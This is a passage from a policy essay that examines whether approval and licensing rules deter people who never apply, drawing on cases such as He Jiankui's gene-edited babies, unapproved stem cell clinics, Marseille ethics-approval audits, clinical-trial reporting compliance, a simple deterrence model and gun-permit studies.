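The experiments ran from March 2017 to November 2018, when He Jiankui made them public by claiming credit for the first gene-edited babies, twin girls. A third child was born later. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him 3 million yuan, a hundred times the maximum in the 2001 rules. Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that the court also convicted two colleagues. He was also banned for life from reproductive medicine, according to MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui sentenced to three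 years in prison for CRISPR babies*.

China then added the missing offense to its criminal code. Since March 1, 2021, anyone who illegally implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo has faced up to seven years in prison, according to China Daily's *China ups IPR protection, lowers criminal liability age in new law amendment* (2020). In January 2026, Liberty Times' *滿血復活？首創「基改嬰兒」賀建奎* (2026), citing a *New York Times* interview, reported that He Jiankui was back in the laboratory, editing genes in mice in Beijing, and could not travel because the authorities had taken his passport.

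McCarthy (2026) reports in *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* that no second case of this kind has come to light. The new law may be part of the reason, but few scientists have the skill or the wish to try, and one who had learned from He Jiankui's arrest would keep the work secret.

McCarthy writes about a girl who died in a gene-editing trial that a leading expert ran at a Shanghai hospital in 2025. Her parents, who had paid $860,000 toward the treatment, say the doctors never warned them that she could die. The hospital's ethics board found that her death was "definitely related" to the treatment, but the penalties were minor, and neither the doctors nor their institutions made the death public. Journalists did so the following year. Joy Zhang of the University of Kent calls this case much more worrying than He Jiankui's because it involved established scientists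 at a prestigious university. Harsher penalties for evading review would not make an institution disclose its ethics board's findings.

### Open for business

Clinics across the United States sell injections of what they call stem cells for conditions from arthritis to lung disease, mostly without FDA approval. Many extract the cells from a patient's own fat. The FDA regards many of these products as drugs that need its approval, but clinics have argued that they are performing surgery with the patient's own tissue, which would exempt them from that requirement.

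Businesses that sell unapproved stem cell treatments advertise, so researchers can count them. In 2016, Leigh Turner, a bioethicist, and Paul Knoepfler, a stem cell biologist, searched the internet and found 351 businesses with 570 clinics. In 2021, Turner counted 1,480 businesses with 2,754 clinics. Some of the increase may come from more thorough searching, but the industry clearly did not shrink under FDA oversight.

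The agency moved slowly. In 2017 it announced a period of leniency for lower-risk products while companies worked out whether they needed approval, and later extended it to May 2021. It sent warning letters but took few companies to court. One company it sued, in Florida, had injected cells from fat into patients' eyes, and three women suffered severe vision loss. A court ordered the company to stop selling the treatment, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2021.

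The FDA lost a similar suit in California in 2022, when a trial judge accepted that the clinics were practicing surgery. In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision and held that the cell mixture was a drug. The ruling strengthened the FDA's claim that such clinics are evaders, but the agency still had to act on it, and some states were loosening their own rules. Since July 2025, Florida has allowed doctors to offer certain stem cell treatments without FDA approval, provided they tell patients so. Such a law does not cancel the federal requirement, but it makes openly violating that requirement look respectable.

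### A committee that could only advise

Researchers at the University of Zurich, by contrast, did take their experiment to a review committee. In late 2024 and early 2025, they posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They wanted to measure how persuasive the comments were, and did not tell forum users that AI had written them. Some of the accounts posed as people with painful personal histories, including a rape victim.

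The faculty's ethics committee had warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments, but the committee's advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers disclosed it to them. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, the team decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly. The researchers had applied for review and the committee did not prohibit the experiment, so the case can't count as evidence that dangerous actors avoid review.

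### Visibility, dependence and legal coverage

Among these cases, the Florida clinic company is the clearest example of legal action stopping someone, and that happened only after patients had lost their sight. Cline and He Jiankui were punished, but only after they had carried out their experiments. The Zurich researchers received a warning. Facebook faced no penalty for skipping review, and Halford died before anyone could impose one. This list leaves out anyone the rules deterred, so it can't show that rules never prevent anything.

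Being noticed doesn't bring punishment by itself. Regulators could easily see what the clinics were doing, yet thousands of outlets stayed open for years. Most of these actors revealed themselves in some way. He Jiankui and Halford wanted recognition, Facebook wanted a publication and the clinics wanted customers. Cline tried to keep his secret, but other scientists were talking. An actor who wanted neither credit nor customers would be much harder to find.

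Dependence on institutions explains more of the difference between Cline and Halford. Both worked at universities that had extended the federal rules to all their research, and both went abroad. The NIH could hurt Cline by withdrawing grants and making new ones harder to win. Halford had private backers and did not expect to live long, so the threat of losing his career would have meant little to him. The comparison is imperfect because Halford's death also ended any case against him personally. But it suggests that funding conditions work best on people who plan to apply for more money.

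Whether punishment was possible depended most on whether the law covered the research. It did not cover Facebook's, and its coverage of the trial on St Kitts was doubtful. Chinese rules did cover He Jiankui, but their penalties for his conduct were so light that prosecutors used the general crime of illegal medical practice instead. The California clinics spent years in court arguing that the drug rules did not cover them, and their case lasted until 2024.

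So the objection's third premise, that nothing else in the regime reaches people who don't apply, is false for Cline, He Jiankui and the Florida company. How much that matters depends on the kind of harm. A court order against a clinic that treats patients every week protects future patients, even if it comes years late. An edited embryo becomes a child within nine months, and sentencing the researcher doesn't reverse the edit.

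## Measured compliance with voluntary and mandatory review

Some researchers have measured how often scientists avoid or break ethics review rules by surveying them anonymously, and others by comparing published papers with the approvals they cite. Both methods find many violations by people the rules cover, but neither can count the people who gave up a project because of the rules. The effect of a legal duty is easier to measure in clinical trials, because a public registry lists the trials whose results are due.

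### What scientists admit

In 2002, Brian Martinson and his colleagues sent a questionnaire to thousands of early- and mid-career scientists in the United States who had NIH grants, and kept the answers anonymous to encourage honesty. ENN reports that 3,247 people replied, roughly 40 percent of recipients. In *Scientists behaving badly*, Martinson, Anderson and de Vries (2005) presented the results as the first quantitative analysis of questionable conduct beyond fabrication, falsification and plagiarism.

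UPI (2005) reported that about a third of respondents admitted to at least one behavior that outside experts considered serious. Less than 2 percent said they had ignored major aspects of the rules on human subjects, but nearly 8 percent said they had circumvented aspects they judged minor.

These scientists depended on federal money, so the rules should have restrained them more than most. The 8 percent figure is probably too low for scientists who study people, because the sample also included chemists, physicists and mathematicians, who rarely have human subjects. It also depends on what respondents considered minor. A researcher may see changing a consent form without asking the board as minor even if the person who signs it may not.

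The 60 percent who did not reply are a bigger problem. If none of them had circumvented the rules, the true figure would be about 3 percent, and if all of them had, it would be over 60 percent. Neither extreme is plausible, but scientists who had circumvented the rules had an extra reason not to reply.

The answers also don't show how many scientists never applied for approval. Someone who circumvents a minor requirement may well have gotten a board's permission and then departed from the plan, so the share who skipped review altogether could be much smaller than 8 percent.

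Gallup tried to get around people's reluctance to confess by asking NIH-funded scientists what misconduct they had seen in others. But its survey used the federal definition of research misconduct, which covers only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, so it did not count colleagues who experimented on patients without approval.

### What published papers reveal

The most detailed audit of ethics approvals concerns the Institut Hospitalo-Universitaire Méditerranée Infection (IHU), a large research hospital in Marseille that became famous for promoting hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. If a study does more than analyze data or samples collected during ordinary care, for example by taking blood from healthy volunteers, French law requires researchers to get advance approval from a regional committee independent of their institution.

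Frank, Florens and colleagues (2023), in *Raising concerns on questionable ethics approvals*, began their audit after noticing the same approval number in several of the institute's papers. They searched Google Scholar and PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published work, and found 456 papers with possible ethical or legal problems. Of these, 248 cited the same approval, number 09-022. The studies involved stool, urine and vaginal samples from adults and children in countries including France, Senegal, Niger and Saudi Arabia. Another 39 papers gave no approval number.

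One approved study can lead to several papers, so a shared number doesn't prove a violation. The auditors needed to know what the committee had approved, but in 2023 they could obtain only an outline of the document.

For *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance in publications* (2026), Frank, Bik and colleagues obtained approval 09-022 and 22 others, some through France's procedure for access to public records. They report that 09-022 covered growing bacteria from stool samples the laboratory already had, but excluded collecting samples specifically for research. By the time of the follow-up, 258 papers had cited the approval, and only 15 looked potentially compatible with its terms.

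Some other mismatches were stranger. Eighteen unrelated papers, including one on tuberculosis screening, cited the approval for a trial of insecticide-treated clothing against body lice among homeless people. A trial of hydroxychloroquine in 80 COVID-19 patients cited an approval for a study of why people self-medicate.

The follow-up examined 2,674 of the institute's publications, of which 1,807 reported research involving people. The auditors had concerns about 853 of these, or 47 percent, and 343 mentioned no ethics approval. The auditors could compare 374 papers with the approvals those papers cited, and most did not match (the article gives the number as both 304 and 283). Eighty-five papers clearly described studies planned in advance, which generally need the regional committee's approval. Only eight of them reported having it, and a journal has since retracted one of those eight because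 the approval did not match the study.

These proportions can't be applied to medical research in general, because the auditors chose the institute when it was already under suspicion. Some of their findings are also in dispute. *PLOS One*'s *Retraction* (2026) of a paper on a stool sample from Senegal quotes the ethics committee at Aix-Marseille University, the institute's partner, as saying that the paper met ethical standards and that the reuse of the number was no cause for concern. The same committee defended another paper, according to the journal's *Editorial Note* (2026), by saying that it used samples from routine care and so needed no outside approval. The auditors themselves dropped 18 papers after journal editors cleared them.

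Official reports nonetheless support the auditors' main conclusion. A report that the university commissioned on eight papers found that seven had broken French law. Government inspectors found that the institute's ethics committee, which had issued most of the disputed approvals, had six members who were close to the institute or had a direct interest in its research. They also found that the committee's form did not describe the study's protocol, so members could hardly judge what would happen to the patients.

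The Marseille researchers only partly fit the objection's description of dangerous actors who never apply. They applied to a friendly committee, then cited its approvals for work that the approvals did not cover. They evaded review for each additional study that needed permission, although their papers made them look like applicants. An auditor who checked only for an ethics statement would have passed all 258 papers that cited approval number 09-022.

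Journals could have asked to see the approvals, but many apparently took the authors' word. As of 2023, the auditors had contacted 85 journals and received replies from 19. One journal had published 135 of the 456 papers, and many members of the institute sat on its editorial board. Under pressure from the auditors, the press and French authorities, journals had retracted 64 of the institute's papers by April 2026 and attached formal expressions of concern to 270.

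Journals had also trusted Joachim Boldt, a German anesthesiologist. In 2011, after doubts about the data in one of his papers prompted an investigation, they began retracting dozens of others because he lacked ethics approval for the research. Requiring approval without checking for it can still deter an honest author who forgot to apply, but it does little to stop one who is willing to lie about having approval.

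### Why the number of evaders can't measure deterrence

Audits of published papers can't find unpublished studies, such as Halford's herpes vaccine trial, and counts of advertisements, such as those for stem cell clinics, miss anyone who doesn't advertise.

Abstainers are even harder to count because they have no misconduct to admit. Researchers could survey scientists about what work they had given up, but many scientists would struggle to say whether they did so because of the board, the cost or a better idea.

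The number of evaders that the authorities catch is almost useless as a measure of deterrence without a count of abstainers. Suppose three countries ban a risky experiment unless it has been approved, and each catches ten researchers who ran it without approval. The table gives invented figures for the researchers in each country who do not apply.

| | Norland | Estmark | Westria |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
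| Would run the experiment if there were no rule | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Give it up because of the rule (abstainers) | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Run it without approval (evaders) | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Evaders whom the authorities catch | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Norland's rule deters 90 percent of the researchers who wanted to run the experiment. Estmark's rule deters nobody, but few researchers there wanted to run it. Westria's rule also deters nobody, and the authorities catch only 10 of the 200 evaders. Newspapers in each country would report ten scandals.

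To tell the countries apart, an investigator would need to know how many researchers wanted to run the experiment and what share of evaders the authorities catch. Random inspections could help estimate the share caught. Estimating how many researchers wanted to run the experiment requires a count from before the rule or from a place without the rule, and hardly anyone has such a count for ethics review.

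### Clinical trials without a legal duty

A clinical trial's sponsor is the company, institution or person responsible for it. Many sponsors list their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry the US government opened in 2000. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* notes that since 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required sponsors to register a trial before enrolling participants if they want to publish it in a member journal.

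Many sponsors register trials that the main American law on trial reporting does not cover. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) counted 316,342 trials on the registry in September 2019 and classified 294,817 of them, or 93 percent, as outside the law's reporting requirements. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, the law excludes observational studies, behavioral experiments and phase 1 drug trials (the earliest tests in people), among others.

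The editors' rule probably accounts for many of these registrations, though some funders and foreign governments also require registration. The registry can't show what share of all trials are registered, because it doesn't include unregistered trials.

Posting a trial's results takes more work than registering the trial, which reveals nothing embarrassing, and the results may disappoint investors. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined both practices in trials of neuropsychiatric drugs that the FDA later approved. Before the 2007 law applied, sponsors had registered 65 of 101 trials but had posted results on the registry for only 10. Some of these trials may have begun before the editors adopted their rule, so the figures don't isolate its effect, but they are consistent with sponsors doing little beyond what journals required.

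British universities did no better under a voluntary standard. The World Health Organization recommends that trial sponsors promptly post a summary of their results. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 the universities had posted no results for about 90 percent of the trials that were due, and had met the organization's standard for only 1.6 percent. The study identified four of the unreported trials as subject to the American law, though a recent court ruling had probably increased that number. The universities may have published many of the missing results in journals.

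Genetic engineering offers an older comparison between voluntary and mandatory rules, though without good numbers. In 1976 the NIH issued guidelines for recombinant DNA experiments, which bound scientists with NIH grants and which companies followed voluntarily. The best-known violators, Martin Cline and the San Francisco laboratory that cloned the insulin gene, both had federal money. This doesn't establish that companies behaved better than universities, because colleagues and rivals talk about what goes on in a university laboratory, while a company can keep outsiders away. Companies also had a special reason to cooperate, since Congress was considering bills that would have bound them by law. If that threat made them careful, their voluntary compliance was partly due to the prospect of a mandatory rule.

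### A legal duty without fines

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within one year of the final data collection for the trial's main outcome. This is a form of notification, not pre-approval, but the registry shows both who owes results and whether they have posted them, a comparison that ethics review doesn't allow.

Disagreement over which trials the law covered lasted until officials wrote detailed regulations, which took effect in January 2017. The regulations also let the FDA fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day. The first results under the new rules were due a year later.

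DeVito and his colleagues repeatedly downloaded the entire registry and used its data fields to identify trials whose results were due. By September 2019, there were 4,209 such trials. Sponsors had posted results for 2,686 of them (63.8 percent), including 1,722 (40.9 percent) on time. The remaining 1,523 had no results. The share posted on time had not improved since July 2018.

Earlier studies had found lower rates. A 2015 study found that 13.4 percent of trials had results within a year. DeVito and colleagues point out that such studies mistakenly counted some trials that the law did not cover, so clearer rules and the threat of fines may explain only part of the difference.

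*FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability* compared trials that ended before the law with later trials, some covered by the law and some not. This helps separate the law's effect from a general trend toward openness. The study concluded that the law was working, although sponsors had posted results for only 73 of the 243 trials in its full sample.

Large sponsors complied far more often than small ones. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and his colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were almost 12 times as high for the most experienced group of sponsors as for the least experienced. Companies had about three times the odds of universities and other sponsors outside industry and government. The US government had the lowest rate, posting results on time for 31.4 percent of its own trials.

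Disorganization seems to explain much of the noncompliance better than concealment does. A failed drug can cost a company a fortune, so if concealment were the main reason for missing results, companies should have complied least, and they didn't. But disorganization doesn't explain everything, because once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. In 2026, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results "far too often".

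The newest official figure suggests modest progress at best. On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Its internal analysis found no results for 29.6 percent of the trials that were very likely subject to the law. The comparable share in 2019 was 36.2 percent, but the FDA selected trials differently, and many sponsors had several more years to post overdue results.

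The FDA has seldom gone beyond reminders. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in 2021 (Morgan Lewis, *Fourteen Years Later, FDA Flexes Its Clinicaltrials.gov Enforcement Authority*, 2021). Between 2013 and April 2026, it sent 232 preliminary notices but only eight formal ones (FDA Law Blog, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). Those eight amount to fewer than three for every thousand trials in the March reminders. In October 2026, the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, 2026).

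The FDA had collected no fines by April 2026, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. That July, the list of notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page still showed no penalties. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that when the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned for tougher action, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary notices but declined to impose fines, replying that it was free to choose whether to do so.

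### What a credible threat adds

The few sponsors that the FDA threatened individually mostly complied. The first notice went to Acceleron, which had tested a cancer drug and then abandoned it. Acceleron had published the results in a paywalled journal in 2019, but added them to the public registry only after the FDA threatened fines. Ocugen, whose eye drug had failed its main test, posted its results within the 30 days that the agency allowed. Both companies complied without paying a fine. However, eight notices are too few to measure how well threats work, and the FDA may have picked sponsors it expected to comply.

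Sponsors also comply when they want something else from the regulator. After the 2007 law applied, the companies behind the approved neuropsychiatric drugs registered all 41 of their trials and posted results for every one, compared with 10 percent before. They posted results for 32 of the 41 within 30 days of the drug's approval. A company with an application before the FDA has a strong reason not to openly violate the agency's other rules.

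The FDA keeps some of this influence after approval. It often approves a drug on the understanding that the company will carry out further studies. According to research described in RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026), companies, which had a product on the American market to protect, completed these studies for nearly nine out of ten such drugs and made the vast majority of the results public.

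Approved drugs are a favorable sample because they come from successful companies with staff who deal with regulators every day. A study of approved drugs leaves out companies like Acceleron, which abandoned its drug and so needed nothing more from the FDA for it. The 100 percent figure therefore shows what is possible when a sponsor depends on the regulator, but not what fines would achieve among small companies and university departments.

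With that caution, the figures give a rough idea of what legal force adds. Sponsors had posted results for about 10 percent of trials at British universities, where reporting was almost entirely voluntary. They had posted results for 64 percent of trials under an American law that in practice brought no fines, and for all 41 trials of the approved drugs, which sponsors also needed the FDA's permission to sell. Differences between the sponsors must explain some of this, but the rise from 10 to 100 percent among trials of the same type of drug is hard to explain without the law. A duty that regulators rarely enforce can still change what organizations do, because many of them have lawyers and administrators whose job is to follow rules. It works less well on sponsors that lack such staff or expect no penalty.

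All these sponsors had registered their trials, so the FDA could identify the late ones by searching a public database. It fined none of them, and difficulty of detection was not the reason. An agency that licenses an activity people can carry out in secret would first have to find the evaders, and would then have to be more willing to punish them than the FDA has been to punish these sponsors.

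## How an approval rule can reach someone who never applies

People who act without approval can suffer for it in three ways, even if they never apply. The authorities may punish them, as a Chinese court punished He Jiankui. Gatekeepers may refuse them something the work needs, such as materials, a building or the kind of grants that Martin Cline lost. They may also lose the usual rewards of the work. The FDA can keep an unapproved drug off the market, and journals have retracted papers whose authors had no ethics approval.

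The objection's first premise, that the regime acts only through decisions on applications, is therefore false if taken literally. The third premise, that nothing else reaches dangerous actors, is harder to judge, because a penalty set in law may still be too unlikely to matter.

### An offense before any harm

Lawsuits and most prosecutions come after the harm. A licensing rule makes it an offense to start the activity without permission, so the authorities can step in while the harm is still preventable.

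The legal economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), named four considerations for choosing between lawsuits after an accident and safety rules before it. Two are administrative costs and whether the regulator or the people creating the risk know more about it. The other two are weaknesses of lawsuits: the person responsible may be unable to pay for all the harm, and may never be sued.

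A company's inability to pay for the harm it causes matters most for disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $100 billion of damage. On average, it imposes $1 billion of harm on other people. But it can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits costs it at most $10 million on average. If the company needs a license, the government can fine it for going ahead without one, whether or not a disaster follows. A 50 percent chance of a $200 million fine would cost the company $100 million on average, ten times as much as the threat of lawsuits.

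Lawsuits remain useful alongside licensing. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell notes that regulators often know too little about a risk to set the right rule, and finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on one.

A licensing offense is also easier to prove than responsibility for an injury. To hold William Halford responsible for his volunteers' symptoms, a court would have had to decide whether his herpes vaccine caused them. If a law had clearly required a license for the trial, a prosecutor could have shown that Halford ran it without one, and would not have needed any evidence about the symptoms.

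A licensing law makes violations easier to prove, but this advantage shrinks when it is unclear what the law covers, as in the dispute over California's stem cell clinics. Making proof easier this way also means punishing people whose unapproved work would have hurt nobody.

### When it pays to apply

In *Crime and punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker analyzed how public spending on police and courts affects the chance of catching and convicting an offender, and how that chance and the size of the punishment affect crime. He suggested that a theory of crime could treat breaking the law like any other choice, without special accounts of criminals' psychology.

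A simple model in the same spirit shows when someone will apply for a license. It uses six quantities:

- B is the benefit of the activity to the person or company that wants to carry it out.
- q is the chance that the licensing office would approve it.
- k is the cost of applying.
- d is the extra cost of working without approval, for instance to keep the work secret.
- p is the chance that the authorities detect unapproved work.
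- S is the sanction for it.

In the model, applicants stop if the office refuses them, and evaders who get caught incur the sanction but keep the benefit. On average, applying then yields qB − k, evading yields B − d − pS, and abstaining yields 0.

Suppose B is 100, k and d are both 10, and S is 200. A careful company has a 70 percent chance of approval, and a reckless one has a 5 percent chance. The table shows what each can expect at different rates of detection.

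| Company and chance of detection | Apply | Evade | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Careful (q = 0.7), p = 0.1 | 60 | 70 | 0 | Evade |
| Careful (q = 0.7), p = 0.3 | 60 | 30 | 0 | Apply |
| Reckless (q = 0.05), p = 0.3 | −5 | 30 | 0 | Evade |
| Reckless (q = 0.05), p = 0.5 | −5 | −10 | 0 | Abstain |

When the authorities catch only one evader in ten, even the careful company does better without a license, so a company's failure to apply is then weak evidence of how dangerous it is. As detection improves, the careful company applies, and eventually the reckless one gives up. The reckless company never applies in any of these cases, but at p = 0.5 the rule still stops it.

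Evading beats applying as long as pS is less than (1 − q)B + k − d, and it beats abstaining as long as pS is less than B − d. With these numbers, the careful company applies once the chance of detection passes 15 percent, but the reckless one keeps evading until it passes 45 percent. The objection is right to the extent that enforcement can seem to work well, because respectable companies are applying, while the most dangerous ones keep working in secret.

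A heavier burden on applicants also leads more people to evade. If a slow review raises the cost of applying from 10 to 40, the detection rate needed to make the careful company apply doubles from 15 to 30 percent. A regulator can therefore reduce evasion by speeding up reviews as well as by hiring more inspectors.

If the authorities can shut down an evader before it gains anything, the reckless company gives up once the chance of detection passes 30 percent instead of 45. The authorities can't do this after an evader has done something irreversible, as He Jiankui did.

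Gatekeepers can restrain a company that the police would probably never catch, because they can make evasion unprofitable without any improvement in detection. At p = 0.1, the reckless company expects to gain 70 by evading. If suppliers refuse to deal with it and so raise its extra costs from 10 to 90, it expects to lose 10 and gives up. It also gives up if buyers avoid unapproved products and its benefit drops from 100 to 25, because it then expects to lose 5.

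### The chance of getting caught

Research on crime suggests that making a sanction harsher is not equivalent to making it more likely. The model treats them as equivalent, so a 10 percent chance of a sanction of 600 deters exactly as well as a 30 percent chance of a sanction of 200. If the model is right, legislators can save money by writing harsher penalties into law instead of hiring inspectors.

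The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, summarizes a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). Its first point is that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the punishment does. In a later chapter, *Deterrence*, Nagin refines criminologists' long-held view that certain punishment deters better than severe punishment. He concludes from recent reviews that the certainty of apprehension is what deters, whatever consequences follow. A review from the research firm NSI (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. It also notes that people's estimates of the risk often, but not always, affect how much they break rules.

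Most research on deterrence concerns ordinary crime, and a company with a legal department may weigh the size of a penalty more rationally than a burglar does. Still, many sponsors of clinical trials missed their deadlines when the FDA could have imposed large daily fines but did not. The 20-year maximum sentence in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might likewise do little to deter a developer who was confident that nobody would find out.

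Detection is sometimes a matter of luck. In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that she thought was vacant. She found an unlicensed laboratory inside, with workers, laboratory mice and containers labeled with the names of infectious diseases. She enforced local building and property rules, and nobody had sent her to look for a laboratory. The following year, federal prosecutors charged the man who ran it with offenses that included distributing COVID-19 tests without the FDA's authorization. They could prove that charge without showing that the laboratory had made anyone ill.

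Either side of the argument can cite the Reedley laboratory. Ordinary inspectors, neighbors and delivery drivers have some chance of discovering any evader, even if the licensing agency does nothing. But a more careful operator would have hidden the hose that gave the laboratory away, and one lucky discovery doesn't show how many other laboratories have gone unnoticed. An agency that relies on luck also can't increase the chance of detection when the danger grows.

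### People whom penalties don't deter

The model fits a company that wants to stay in business. It fits some of the most worrying actors badly.

People with little to lose are one such group. A court can't collect more than a defendant has. If the reckless company has assets of only 40, it can expect to gain 50 by evading even if the authorities are certain to catch it. Owners can exploit this by putting a risky project into a separate company with hardly any assets. Prison can deter people without money, but it does little to deter someone who, like Halford, doesn't expect to live long.

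Ideological actors may value the activity so much that no realistic penalty would deter them. If someone puts the benefit at 1,000 instead of 100, evading is worth 790 even when detection is certain, while applying with a 70 percent chance of success is worth only 690. A researcher who believes that a delay will cause thousands of deaths might reason this way without malice. Such people are easier to stop than to deter with penalties. If the authorities can shut the work down before it succeeds in nine cases out of ten, the same person expects to lose 90 by evading.

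Governments are even harder to reach with an approval rule. A license rule applies to a state's own agencies only if the state will enforce it against itself. The US Public Health Service, for example, continued the Tuskegee study for six years after announcing its own review policy. A foreign government has no reason to fear another country's licensing office. Other countries can threaten it with trade sanctions or refuse to sell it equipment, but these are foreign policy measures that don't depend on a licensing law.

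The model also assumes that people know the rule and can roughly estimate their chance of being caught. A careless company may never find out that it needs a license, and a confident one may think it can't be caught. A letter from the regulator might do more to change these companies' behavior than a heavier fine. Similarly, Acceleron posted its trial results after one notice from the FDA.

### Do criminals ignore gun permits?

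Opponents of gun control often raise the same objection when they argue that criminals don't obey gun laws. Researchers can test it better for gun laws than for ethics review, because they can compare homicide counts before and after a law takes effect, and against those in other states. These counts also reflect the law's effect on people who never apply for a license and so don't appear in licensing records.

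American federal law requires a background check when someone buys a gun from a licensed dealer, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. The check usually takes minutes. Federal law doesn't regulate private sales, although 21 states and the District of Columbia have extended checks to most private handgun sales. A permit-to-purchase law also requires the buyer to get a license from a government authority before the sale. Some states require safety training or a test as well.

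Connecticut adopted such a law in 1995, and Missouri repealed its own in 2007. *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide* (McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, 2020) estimates the effects using data from 1985 to 2017. It compares each state with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of other states whose death rates had followed a similar path before the law changed. If the state's death rate then departs from the blend's, and nothing else important has changed there, the difference is an estimate of the law's effect.

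According to OrthoAtlanta's *Gun Licensing Laws Help Keep Murders, Suicides Down*, a news summary of the study, Connecticut's licensing law was associated with a 28 percent fall in firearm homicides and a 33 percent fall in firearm suicides. After Missouri repealed its licensing law, firearm homicides rose 47 percent and firearm suicides rose 23.5 percent. In Maryland, which introduced background checks for handgun buyers without requiring a license, firearm homicides rose 17.5 percent.

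Data from a wider set of states show a smaller effect in the same direction. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* found that firearm homicide rates were 18.3 percent lower with a permit requirement for all guns, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 32 percent. Background checks alone made no detectable difference. Permits had no association with homicides by other means, which is consistent with permits working by keeping guns away from people rather than permit states becoming safer in general.

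There are good reasons for caution about the larger figures. Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, reviewed 17 studies that used this method and found the evidence for permit laws compelling. But the permit studies they list cover only Connecticut and Missouri, and a handful of academics wrote much of this literature, one of whom co-authored seven of the 17 studies. The estimates also depend on the method. An earlier study put the fall in Connecticut's firearm homicides at 40 percent, but a simpler comparison with other states gave a smaller fall. For suicides, a second method confirmed the Connecticut result but not the Missouri one.

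Other laws changed in both states. Connecticut increasingly used a law that lets police temporarily remove guns from people who threaten to harm themselves or others. Missouri lowered the minimum age for carrying a concealed weapon in 2011 and 2014, while researchers were still measuring the effects of the repeal. A synthetic control can't separate the effects of one law from those of another that takes effect in the same years.

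Some critics attack the researchers' motives instead. Lee Williams, who writes for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, complains in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report* that the philanthropists Laura and John Arnold paid for the think tank RAND's prominent review of gun research. The funding, which RAND acknowledges, is a reason to check its work closely, but Williams doesn't discuss the permit studies, so his complaint doesn't refute their results.

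RAND is more cautious about permits than many supporters of gun control. In the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review, released in January, RAND (2026) cited "increased confidence" that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce total and firearm homicides. It rates this as "limited evidence", according to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026). That rating is below "moderate" and well below "supportive", the top grade, which RAND gives to the evidence that safe-storage laws reduce gun deaths among children. The previous edition had already found limited evidence that licensing may reduce mass shootings (The Trace, 2024). County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws*, by contrast, calls the evidence on homicides and suicides "strong". RAND's rating seems more accurate, because the most detailed estimates are based on two states.

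Even limited evidence counts against the claim that criminals ignore gun laws. If a permit requirement reduces firearm homicides at all, it must keep guns from some people who would have killed with them, though the studies can't show how. The authorities may have refused some of these people a permit, in which case the review worked as intended and the result isn't evidence about non-applicants. Others may never have applied, and found that sellers wanted to see a permit or that fewer guns were reaching the illegal market. Background checks alone also turn away buyers whom the law disqualifies, yet their results are weak, which makes it less likely that refusals explain the whole reduction.

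*Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* notes that guns used in crimes in strict states often come from states with looser rules. A permit law in one state therefore raises the cost of an illegal gun there without cutting off the supply. But the same study, which covers 2000 to 2019, found an association between permit laws and fewer gun deaths in neighboring states as well, so those states may share some of the benefit.

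If the estimated 28 percent reduction in Connecticut is right, 72 percent of the expected firearm homicides still happened. A reduction of that size is a great success for a homicide law, but it would be far less reassuring for an activity in which one evader could cause a catastrophe.

### Suppliers who can refuse

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they might have prevented but didn't commit or chiefly profit from. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and proposals to penalize employers who hire immigrants without legal status.

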